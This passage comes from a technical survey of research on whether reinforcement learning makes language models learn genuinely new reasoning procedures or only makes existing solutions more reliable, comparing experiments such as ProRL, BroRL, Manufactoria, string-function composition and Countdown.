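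Programming problems avoid most of the difficulty with lucky guesses, because a wrong program seldom passes a full set of unit tests. Yue and colleagues still found that base models overtook trained ones given enough attempts. Wen and colleagues cite a contrary result from the AceReason-Nemotron developers, who reported that the trained model kept its advantage on LiveCodeBench v6 with up to 1,024 attempts. When Wu and colleagues gave the 7B version and its base model 2,048 attempts on that benchmark, the base model solved 84 of 131 problems and the trained model 83. On the larger v5 set, an earlier ProRL model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 10 problems and lost 21 relative to its base model, while AceReason-Nemotron-7B gained 5 and lost 6. So where lucky guesses are least likely, the smaller model solved fewer problems after training, the 7B model solved about as many, and neither solved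 many that its base model could not.

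## The view that reinforcement learning can teach new procedures

Most of the evidence for the sharpening view comes from fairly short training on familiar kinds of problem. Yue and colleagues' own longest run lasted 450 steps, on olympiad-level mathematics problems of a type that is common on the web. Researchers who think reinforcement learning can teach new procedures attribute the limit found in that work to this training setup. They think the base model could already solve most such problems given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had little to add except reliability. They expect a different outcome from longer training on tasks the base model cannot do, provided the reward gives some guidance before the first complete success.

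### Longer training on more kinds of task

NVIDIA developed ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, to find out what happens when training continues for thousands of steps. Its technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a training set of about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in competition mathematics, 24,000 in programming, 25,000 in science, 37,000 logic puzzles and 10,000 instruction-following exercises. The 96 kinds of logic puzzle came from Reasoning Gym, a library of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. Mathematics and science answers earned a reward of 1 or 0. The other three types could earn partial credit, such as the share of test cases that a program passed.

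The main obstacle to a long training run is that the model settles early on a narrow set of answers. The rollouts for a prompt then tend to get the same score, which gives GRPO no training signal. The NVIDIA team sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, but found that this only delayed the narrowing. They also let a token's probability rise further in one update than it could fall, and they discarded prompts on which all 16 rollouts succeeded or all failed. A small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) helped most.

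In a long run, though, the penalty grows large enough to hold back further learning. The team therefore replaced the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the model in training, and restarted the optimiser. Validation scores were falling at the end of the first run, but rose again after a reset with all other settings unchanged. The third run ended when the model began to repeat its answers without stopping, so the team added a penalty for answers that did not end properly. The training took at least eight runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. ProRL is therefore evidence about long training under close supervision, with people changing the settings whenever progress stopped.

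ProRL raised the model's single-attempt scores by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on the puzzles. Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already undergone SFT on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. That model could already reason at length, so the gains are unlikely to come from learning to do so. But the result does not show what reinforcement learning would do for a model that had only been pretrained. Some of the gain on puzzles may come from learning the required format, since the prompts asked for answers inside special tags.

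Sharpening could explain higher accuracy on one attempt. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* makes the stronger claim that the model achieved strong pass rates on tasks where the base model always failed. But "always" can only mean in every sample drawn. In Wu and colleagues' test on graphs with 20 vertices, a base model that seemed incapable on one attempt solved most of the problems when given thousands. Across their full set of questions, the problems that only the base model solved also outnumbered those that only the ProRL model solved. Long training on varied tasks clearly made some very rare solutions routine, but it did not widen the overall range of problems the model could solve.

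### What the Creativity Index measures

NVIDIA also reports that ProRL's outputs overlap less with pretraining text than before, and takes this as a sign of "true innovation". The ProRL researchers used the Creativity Index to measure this overlap. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) introduced the index in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* to compare human and machine prose. It estimates how much of a text someone could assemble from snippets already on the web. For a chosen length L, a program marks every word that belongs to a run of at least L words found in a large reference collection. The share of words left unmarked is the text's L-uniqueness, and the index is the sum of L-uniqueness over a range of lengths.

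Suppose the first six words of a ten-word sentence appear on the web in that order, and nothing else in the sentence matches. When L is 5 or 6, four of the ten words stay unmarked, so L-uniqueness is 0.4. When L is 7, nothing matches, so L-uniqueness is 1. The sum over these three lengths is 1.8. This sum can range from 0 for a sentence copied whole to 3 for one that shares no run of five words with the web. The program can also count close paraphrases as matches. Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than language models. Prompts telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

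The index is a reasonable test for copied wording, but it does not measure whether a method is new. A textbook method explained in unusual words scores higher than an original proof written in stock phrases. Training on generated puzzles could also raise the index simply because lists of coordinates and vertex numbers seldom match anything on the web. ProRL's lower overlap is therefore weak evidence that the model learned new procedures.

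### More attempts per problem

ProRL's gains eventually slowed. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports an average mathematics score of 60.1 after 2,000 steps and 61.7 after 3,000. Another 535 steps of the same training raised it only to 62.0, and the puzzle score rose and then fell back. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) attributed the slowdown to too little exploration. They continued training from the 3,000-step model with 512 rollouts per prompt instead of 16. Their co-author Fang Wu had led the work on *The Invisible Leash*.

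| Training after step 3,000 | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 steps | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts, 134 steps | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts, 419 steps | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

More rollouts help partly because they find rarer successes. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 contains a success 1.6% of the time and a group of 512 contains one 40% of the time. Liu and colleagues also analysed what one update does to correct answers that nobody sampled. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so when the update makes the sampled correct answers more likely, the extra probability comes from elsewhere, and some of it may come from other correct answers. In their simplified model, where an answer is a single token, the harm that a correct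 token of probability p can suffer in this way, or cause if it is an incorrect one, depends on

p²(1 − p)ᴺ

where N is the number of rollouts. The factor (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that the token never comes up. For p = 0.01 it is 0.85 with 16 rollouts and 0.006 with 512, so the larger group removes nearly all of the risk. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, none of the correct tokens lost probability once N was large enough.

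This may explain some of the losses that Wu and colleagues counted, and it offers a way to reduce them. It helps less with even rarer answers. If p is one in a million, (1 − p)ᴺ is above 0.999 even with 512 rollouts, so the answer almost certainly remains unsampled and unprotected.

The gains are also modest. After about 140 hours of training each, the two methods differed by a third of a percentage point on average. The difference was statistically clear because the comparison covered more than 10,000 results. On a few benchmarks neither method improved steadily, and Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 rollouts may be too few for the harder problems. BroRL shows that ProRL's plateau was at least partly due to its settings. But the scores in the table are averages over problems, and they could have risen by the same amount if the model had only become more reliable at solutions it could already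 produce.

### Learning an invented programming language

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) designed a more direct test in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their benchmark, DELTA, has the same lead author as OMEGA and consists of programming problems in separate families. One group of families comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares. A "puller" removes the front square and routes the robot according to the square's colour, and a "painter" adds a square to the back. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the exit and rejects one that loops forever.

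The researchers replaced the game's drawings with a text language of their own and generated new puzzles, so no pretraining text could contain the solutions. Every prompt explains the language in full. In the HAS family, the factory must accept any tape that contains a given sequence anywhere, such as one blue square followed by three reds (BRRR). There were 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has 4 billion parameters and was already instruction-tuned. It solved none of the problems in 128 attempts.

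Training with the usual all-or-nothing reward did not improve the model, because every rollout failed. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases passed. The table shows the effect of this change on a group of four programs, none of them fully correct.

| Program | Share of tests passed | Advantage, all-or-nothing reward | Advantage, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | −1.41 |
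| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | +1.41 |

Partial credit gives the four failed programs different scores, so the optimiser can move the model towards programs like D. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, and hardly any programs passed every test. One likely reason is that a factory can get a good partial score without doing the task. For example, if most of the test tapes lack the target sequence, a factory that rejects every robot will pass most of the tests.

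From this point Sun and colleagues switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the rate rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved essentially all of the test problems. The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS, and with the 4B model on another Manufactoria family, in which the tape has to match a pattern with repeats. On that family, performance collapsed when training ran too long.

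Rewards were rare during the long flat period, but not absent. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. If one program in a thousand was correct, most steps included a success. A lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of about 3.9, while each failure has −0.26, so a single correct program is strongly reinforced. This makes later successes more likely, and they are reinforced in turn. If each step multiplied the odds of success by the same factor, the rise from 0.01% to 1% would take as long as the rise from 1% to 50%, but only the second would be visible on a linear scale. A sudden jump in the curve therefore does not prove that the model learned suddenly.

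The researchers call the jump "grokking", a term for when small networks memorise their training examples and only much later do well on new ones. The comparison is loose, because here even the score on the training problems was close to zero until the jump.

Two printed answers to the BRRR problem suggest what changed. Before training, the model already planned a finite-state machine, a standard device that keeps track of how much of the sequence it has seen. Its program was wrong because it rejected a tape as soon as a square did not fit, so it would miss the BRRR in RBRRR. After training, the program went back to the right earlier state and kept looking. It also handled yellow and green squares, which the first answer had ignored. If these examples are typical, the general idea came from earlier training, and reinforcement learning taught the model a new procedure for carrying it out correctly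 in an unfamiliar language.

The recipe also fails on some problems, such as the PREPEND family, where the factory has to put given colours at the front of the tape. Painters can only add squares at the back, so the program has to add the new colours and then move the entire old tape behind them. Partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed all the tests.

Training on easier families can replace partial credit, but only if those families are related to the target. After some basic problems, a model trained on pattern matching went on to master HAS, but one trained on comparing binary numbers, which is about equally difficult, did not. Putting earlier successes back into the training groups shortened the flat period before the jump, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Adding feedback about failed tests also shortened the flat period, but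 made training less stable.

### Worked solutions from a teacher

Partial credit requires a task in which some failures are better than others, and most mathematics problems are graded only on whether the final answer is right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a stronger model's solutions instead. Their method, boundary-aware Curriculum RL, has three stages. First, the student model attempts each of about 1,950 training problems up to 256 times, to identify those it rarely or never solves. Next, a teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the student learns to imitate them through SFT. Finally, the student trains with GRPO on problems in a chosen difficulty range. The researchers ran this cycle three times for each of five models and compared the results with ordinary RLVR.

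The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, calculated from the published scores.

| Starting model | Pass@1: base | Pass@1: ordinary RLVR | Pass@1: curriculum | Pass@256: base | Pass@256: ordinary RLVR | Pass@256: curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 8.0 | 26.5 | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.7 | 26.6 | 30.1 | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 19.8 | 13.7 | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
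| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.1 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with the curriculum and fell by 0.5 with ordinary RLVR. Across the five models, the base model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 other cases that their base models had solved.

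The individual numbers should be read with caution. One table in the paper gives the curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B a pass@1 of 63.9 on MATH500, but another gives 46.1 and lists 63.9 as the score for two attempts. Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model distilled to reason at length, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on one attempt, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. A tight limit on answer length, or a checker that missed some of the model's answers, could produce such a low score. If so, part of the gain might come from learning to finish within the limit or to format answers so that the checker recognises them.

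It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The curriculum differs from ordinary RLVR in its teacher solutions, choice of problems and repeated rounds, and the paper reports no run that used the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning afterwards. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, distillation alone raised pass@k at every k, though with far more examples.

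The teacher's contribution could be substantial even with so few solutions. The prompt instructed the teacher to check its work halfway through, try another approach and review the argument at the end, and these habits could help on many problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number of training problems that the model never solved fell from 113 to 45. The teacher had written solutions to 60 problems from the unsolved group over the three rounds, so imitation could account for much of that decline. Imitation cannot explain the test results as simply, because the teacher's solutions were for training problems.

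Qwen3-8B is an exception, because ordinary RLVR, which uses no teacher, raised its pass@256 by 14 points and beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks. So for at least one model, most of the gain did not require outside solutions. Measuring the teacher's contribution for the other models would require one run with the teacher's solutions alone and another with the same choice of problems but no teacher.

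### Discovery or amplification

Supporters of the sharpening view can reply that a model which fails 128 times may still have some chance of success. Cai and colleagues give a formula for how large that chance could be. If K independent attempts all fail, then with 95% confidence the chance of success on each is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/K)

A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The evidence from Manufactoria is stronger because the model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. Those 12,800 failures put its average chance of success below about 0.023%. The failed run with the all-or-nothing reward suggests a similarly low rate, because it would have produced a success every six or seven steps if one program in 5,000 had been correct.

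None of this shows that the chance was zero, and no amount of sampling could. Defenders of the second view answer that requiring zero probability would make their claim impossible to prove for any language model, since a softmax gives every finite text some probability. They ask instead whether the model can produce a solution in a practical number of attempts, and by that standard the trained model gained an ability. But this standard makes "new" relative to a sampling budget, and a laboratory with a hundred times the budget might call the same result sharpening.

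A second objection is that the successful experiments gave the model outside help. This applies much more to Cai and colleagues' work, where a teacher's solution shows the student what to write, than to Manufactoria. Manufactoria's partial credit uses the same test cases as the all-or-nothing reward and reveals only how many a program passed, so the model has to find the program itself. Partial credit depends on people having written tests that reward useful progress, which is easier for programs than for proofs or essays. Manufactoria therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning can take a model from no observed successes to near-perfect performance when the reward distinguishes between better and worse failed attempts.

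Critics can also point out that HAS is one narrow family, and that its test problems differ from the training problems mainly in the colours of the target sequence. One clear case is enough to show that reinforcement learning can teach a new procedure, but one family is very little evidence that it usually does, especially when the same approach failed on PREPEND. Sun and colleagues obtained wider transfer on ball-simulation tasks, but almost none to problems that needed a different method.

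The models in all these experiments had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. A frontier system trained with a similar algorithm also needs differences in reward to learn, but the point at which it stops finding any successes could be very different. A larger model may occasionally solve problems that a 4B model never solves, and its developers can run far more rollouts.

An experiment could separate discovery from amplification by comparing the base model's initial chance of success with the number of attempts made in training. The two phases of the HAS run before the jump produced roughly 420,000 programs over about 550 steps. If the base model wrote a correct program once in 10,000 attempts, it would have produced about 42 by chance, and the reward would only have needed to make them more common. If its chance was one in a billion, the expected number would be 0.0004, and the first successes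 must have come from changes that training had already made.

Researchers could test this by sampling the same number of programs, 420,000, from the base model without training it, fine-tuning a fresh copy on any that passed, and measuring that copy on the test problems. If the copy mastered HAS, amplifying rare answers would be enough to explain the result. If the base model produced no correct program, the partial-credit stage must have done more than amplify rare answers. A further run could shuffle the partial scores among the programs in each group. This would show whether the information in the scores mattered or whether any training would have had the same effect, as random rewards did for some Qwen models.

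Even a clear result might be disputed. Suppose a correct factory requires eight routing decisions, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It will write a fully correct program about once in 15,000 attempts, although it often gets each individual decision right.

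## The view that reinforcement learning combines and extends skills already present

The model in that example often makes single routing decisions correctly but very rarely gets all eight right. On the third view, this is the usual situation in which reinforcement learning helps. Pretraining and SFT supply the parts of a solution, and reinforcement learning trains the model to combine them or keep applying them for longer than earlier examples required. If this view is right, the model should succeed on problems unlike the training prompts when the base model has the parts, and fail when a part is missing.

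### Composing invented string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this prediction with 25 functions they invented. Each function changes a string in a fixed way, for example by sorting its letters or appending its mirror image. The functions had meaningless names, such as func_16, so a model could not guess what a function did from its name. The model had to predict the output without writing code.

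Let f remove adjacent repeated letters and let g write a string twice. Applied to "noon", the two orders give different results:

g(f("noon")) = g("non") = "nonnon"

f(g("noon")) = f("noonnoon") = "nonon"

To get this right, a model has to know what each function does, apply the inner one first and pass its output to the outer one. Yuan and colleagues call this a Level 2 problem because it uses two functions. If h removes vowels, then h(g(f("noon"))), which equals "nnnn", is a Level 3 problem.

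They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the single functions. They showed the model one definition at a time, collected its correct worked predictions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to memorise what each name meant. This became the base model for reinforcement learning, which used only function names and a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers also split the functions into two groups, training on problems from one and testing on combinations from the other.

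Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on deeper compositions. Reinforcement learning on pairs generalised much further, raising accuracy from about 5% to 30% on three functions and from about 1% to 15% on four, although training had included neither. The model was still far from composing perfectly, since it would have solved 0.9³, or 73%, of the three-function problems if it had applied each function correctly 90% of the time and made no other mistakes. Some of the shortfall may arise because intermediate strings can be longer and stranger than those in the single-function practice.

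Imitation on the same pairs did not have this effect. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from the model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them, but accuracy on three functions improved by less than one percentage point. The model wrote its own examples under both methods, so a better teacher cannot explain the difference. But reinforcement learning also penalised wrong answers and used fresh samples at every step, and the comparison does not show which of these mattered.

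The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the answers to three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning, more than half ignored the composition and dealt with only one function, and most of the rest misread the nesting. After training on pairs, none ignored the composition, and the main cause of failure was misapplying a single function. The models trained on single functions or by imitation still failed in much the same way as the base model.

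Yuan and colleagues gave the models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On easy problems, with one or two functions, the base model narrowed the gap as the number of attempts grew, much as Yue and colleagues had found on public benchmarks. On hard problems, with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points on one attempt to about 25 with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues take this as support for the objection that models have little left to learn from reinforcement learning on public benchmarks.

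The skill also carried over to Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. The researchers gave some models SFT on two-number puzzles, but used no Countdown problems in reinforcement learning.

| SFT | Reinforcement learning on strings | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| String functions only | Single functions and pairs | Complete failure |
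| String functions and two-number Countdown | None | About 17% |
| String functions and two-number Countdown | Single functions | About 20% |
| String functions and two-number Countdown | Single functions and pairs | 35% |

Practice at combining string functions therefore helped with combining numbers, but only in a model that had learned the arithmetic. The model may have carried over something more general than composition, such as a habit of continuing until it had used every item in the problem. The best model solved only about 6% of problems with four numbers.

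### New expression shapes in Countdown

Nested functions form a chain in which each step needs only the previous step's output, but Countdown solutions can also branch. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each solution as a tree and replaced its numbers with letters, so that 9/3 + 1 becomes the pattern A/B + C. They counted expressions as the same pattern if they differed only in the order of a sum or product.

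Park and colleagues also corrected a bias in the usual way of generating Countdown puzzles. A random generator can produce the pattern A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one, so ordinary puzzle sets consist largely of easy sums. They sampled the patterns about equally often, then trained pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers.

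In the main test of composition, the researchers removed A/B + C and all the four-number patterns that extend it, such as A/(B + C) + D, from the training set. The 1.5B model still learned to use the missing patterns, first with three numbers and then with four. The base model could already write expressions with these patterns, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even when the researchers drew 512 times as many samples as in training. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model when to use patterns it could already write.

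Some expression shapes remained difficult. For example, one can make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 by writing 8/(3 − 8/3), since the bracket equals 1/3. A model that writes from left to right has to write "8 /" before it reaches the calculation that justifies it. The table shows the share of four-number expressions of each shape that were correct.

| Shape of the division | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
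| Two numbers divided by two | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Three numbers divided by one | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| One number divided by three | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Park and colleagues call this a "lookahead bottleneck" and consider it a fundamental barrier, but their figures suggest a milder effect. The gap between the last two rows is 16 points for the smallest model but only 1 and 3 points for the others. For subtraction, the 7B model did slightly better when the three numbers came second. The difficulty also did not appear in a comparison with SFT, so it seems to come from how reinforcement learning explores rather than from the puzzles.

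### When a part is missing

Nobody can say for certain which skills an ordinary language model learned in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. Each problem had an underlying calculation and a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and the researchers could change either one separately. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

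In one experiment, the pretraining data included problems of 2 to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in a second. The researchers varied the second setting's share of the data, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 samples, split evenly between the two settings. The models failed to learn the second setting when it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, they could solve problems in that setting with as many as 20 operations.

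This is stronger evidence than a failure on an unpractised setting would be, because every model practised the second setting during reinforcement learning. Without some basis from pretraining, practice with a reward did not help, presumably because early attempts almost never succeeded. But the 1% threshold should not be applied to other models. In this corpus, 1% is about 100 million tokens, and few specialised subjects make up 1% of the text used to train a large commercial model. How often the model succeeds when reinforcement learning begins is probably a more useful measure.

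A second experiment supports that reading. Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with up to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning to train copies of it on problems of different difficulty. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one attempt but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too far beyond the base model's ability. The researchers call the useful range the "edge of competence". They think it reconciles the other two views, because the studies behind those views trained models on problems in different ranges of difficulty.

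Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, derived a similar pattern from the objective with a KL penalty. If the base model succeeds with probability Q, the gain at the optimum is largest when

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(1/(2β)))

With β at 0.25, the gain is largest for a starting success rate of about 12%, which the optimal policy raises to 88%. A starting rate of 0.1% rises only to about 5%, and a starting rate of 90% has little room to improve. With a smaller β, the largest gain occurs at a much lower starting rate.

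Ni and colleagues also trained small four-layer networks from scratch on two operations. One replaces each character according to a fixed table, turning "TSKE3" into "4EUOT". The other moves the first character to the end, turning "4EUOT" into "EUOT4". The researchers defined four ways a problem could be new.

| Test | Familiar problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | One or two replacements | Three replacements |
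| Input length | Five or six characters | Seven characters |
| Token representation | One set of symbols | A second set, such as lower-case letters |
| Composition | Two replacements, or two shifts | One of each |

Ni and colleagues mixed different amounts of the new problems into 67 million pretraining examples. They then used 2,000 familiar problems for SFT and 1,000 problems, either familiar or new, for GRPO. In all four tests, GRPO improved performance on the new problems only when they overlapped substantially with what the model had already learned. The gains grew with the share of new problems in pretraining, until performance approached its maximum. The researchers conclude that GRPO strengthens the pretrained model's tendencies and cannot discover new reasoning.

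The composition test is hard to compare with Yuan and colleagues' result. Ni and colleagues' networks had processed only these strings, whereas Llama's training data almost certainly included a lot of program code with one function nested inside another. The small networks may have lacked not only the particular combination but also the general idea of passing one operation's output to another. Yuan and colleagues also used 50,000 problems for reinforcement learning, 50 times as many as Ni and colleagues. So a failure in the small networks shows what can happen when a part is absent, but not how often large language models lack one.

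A part can also be missing because SFT has displaced it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, where counting returns to 0 after 10, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations. For example, starting from 7, adding 3 gives 10, adding 10 gives 9, and multiplying by 4 gives 3. Other problems gave the result and asked for the starting number.

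The researchers wrote SFT solutions in two styles. Forward solutions apply the operations in order, with an unknown x if necessary, and suit problems that ask for the result. Backward solutions start at the end and undo the operations, which suits problems that ask for the starting number. One model was trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward solutions, and a third on both, with the styles assigned at random. SFT used problems with two to five operations, and GRPO used problems with six to nine. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems before and after GRPO.

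| SFT solutions | Find the result: before | Find the result: after | Find the starting number: before | Find the starting number: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 |

The model that had seen both styles learned within about 40 steps to use the right one for each problem, and its accuracy with each style kept improving for much longer. Neither of the other models improved on the type of problem its style did not suit. Yet the model trained only on backward solutions had surely met ordinary forward arithmetic in pretraining. This suggests that a skill counts as present for reinforcement learning only if the model still uses it in its samples, and 20 passes over 2,048 examples in a single style may have been enough to stop the model from doing so.

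The gains also depended on training with longer problems. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated GRPO with problems of two to five operations, the single-style models got slightly worse on longer ones. The model with both styles improved from 47% to 60% overall, compared with 95.7% after GRPO on the longer problems. The models could learn to choose between known methods from easy problems, but they needed harder problems to learn to extend a method.

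### Isolated skills and whole tasks

Small tasks are easier to write and check, which gives developers a practical reason to train skills one at a time. OMEGA gave early evidence against this approach. Sun and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often scored above 69% on each but improved little on problems that needed both, except when the two skills were conceptually close.

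*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on isolated skills with training on whole tasks. The tasks used operations on data structures, the standard ways programs store information. A single-step problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound problem adds further steps, such as deleting the item at position 0 to get [2, 4, 3] and then inserting 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3].

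He and colleagues trained one copy of their main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on single steps and another on compound problems, using the same number of GRPO training steps for each. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. The compound problems required repeating one operation, alternating between insertions and deletions, or combining results from separate branches. Single-step training helped a little with repetition and hardly at all with the other two kinds. Compound training improved performance on all three and worked about as well as single-step training on single steps. Instruction-tuned OLMo 3 (7B) and Llama 3.1 (8B) models showed the same pattern on alternating operations.

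A short argument explains the asymmetry. Suppose ε is a model's error rate on single steps. Its chance of failing a compound problem is then at most

C · ε

where C measures how much more often the steps of compound problems come up there than in single-step practice. If practice covers those steps in the right proportions, C equals the number of steps. With a 1% error rate and ten steps, the chance of failure is at most 10%. But suppose every compound problem contains one kind of step that made up only a thousandth of the practice. The model could get that step wrong every time, scoring 99.9% in practice and failing every compound problem. In the other direction there is no such gap. Unless mistakes can cancel out, a model that solves 90% of compound problems must get the first step right at least 90% of the time.

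The comparison slightly favoured the model trained on compound problems, because each compound problem contains several operations and so gives more practice per answer. This extra practice cannot explain the branching results, because every model scored almost perfectly on the single steps. As the problems grew longer, the score of the model trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero. The model trained on compound problems did much better, although its score also fell sharply.

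Compound training improved performance only slightly on tasks that called for skills outside the training set, such as handling several dimensions or translating a story into a data structure. In a pilot test closer to practical use, He and colleagues trained the model to turn requests into calls to software functions. Training on requests that needed one call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked for both.

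In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused Yuan and colleagues' string tasks to study what models learn from compound examples. They distinguish skills, such as removing vowels, from routing, which determines where each skill gets its input. A problem might require the model to sort the output of the last function, or to return to a string from two steps earlier. SFT examples show skills and routing together, so a model can learn a whole sequence without learning that its parts can be separated. Reinforcement learning produces variations on these sequences, and reward reinforces the choices that make success more likely.

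The size of that effect depends on how often a choice already occurs. Let p be the share of answers that contain a certain routing choice, Δ the difference it makes to the success rate, and s the overall success rate. Among successful answers, the choice is more common by

p(1 − p)Δ / s

If 20% of answers pass the first function's output to the second, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 20% of the time, the overall success rate s is 28%. Answers that pass the output on make up about 43% of the successful answers, more than twice their 20% share of all answers.

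In experiments by Kong and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning on compound problems performed as well on single functions as models trained directly on those functions, and they also generalised to new combinations. When the researchers left a skill or a type of routing out of reinforcement learning, practising it alone did not correct the resulting weakness, but practising compound problems that used it did. They got the best results on new combinations when supervised fine-tuning (SFT) covered all the parts and reinforcement learning concentrated on combinations that SFT had not included.

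### Why the results differ

A result in *Select and Improve* seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Krishnamurthy and colleagues joined their arithmetic problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts brought large gains when SFT had included two-part problems, but none when SFT had included only the separate problems. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning extends composition but does not teach it from scratch. They acknowledge the tension with the string experiment, where SFT had covered only single functions.

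A result from DELTA, the programming benchmark by Sun, Cao and colleagues that also contains Manufactoria, does not fit OMEGA's. In DELTA's ball-simulation tasks, the model must write a program that calculates the motion of balls bouncing inside a container, and different families of problems add features such as gravity or a rotating container. The trained model succeeded about 60 to 70% of the time on problems that combined features from different families.

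| Experiment | Problems in reinforcement learning | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| OMEGA | Separate skills | Little gain in most cases |
| DELTA, ball simulation | Separate families | 60 to 70% success |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Near zero on three functions |
| Yuan and colleagues | Pairs | About 30% on three functions |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, no combinations in SFT | Three to five parts | No gain |
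| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, two-part problems in SFT | Three to five parts | Large gain |
| He and colleagues | Single operations | Little or no gain |
| He and colleagues | Sequences of operations | Clear gain |

The choice of training problems explains most of the differences between the results in the table. In three of the four experiments that trained models only on separate skills, the models hardly combined those skills. Yuan and colleagues explain OMEGA's result by its choice of training problems, and their own failed run with single functions supports this explanation.

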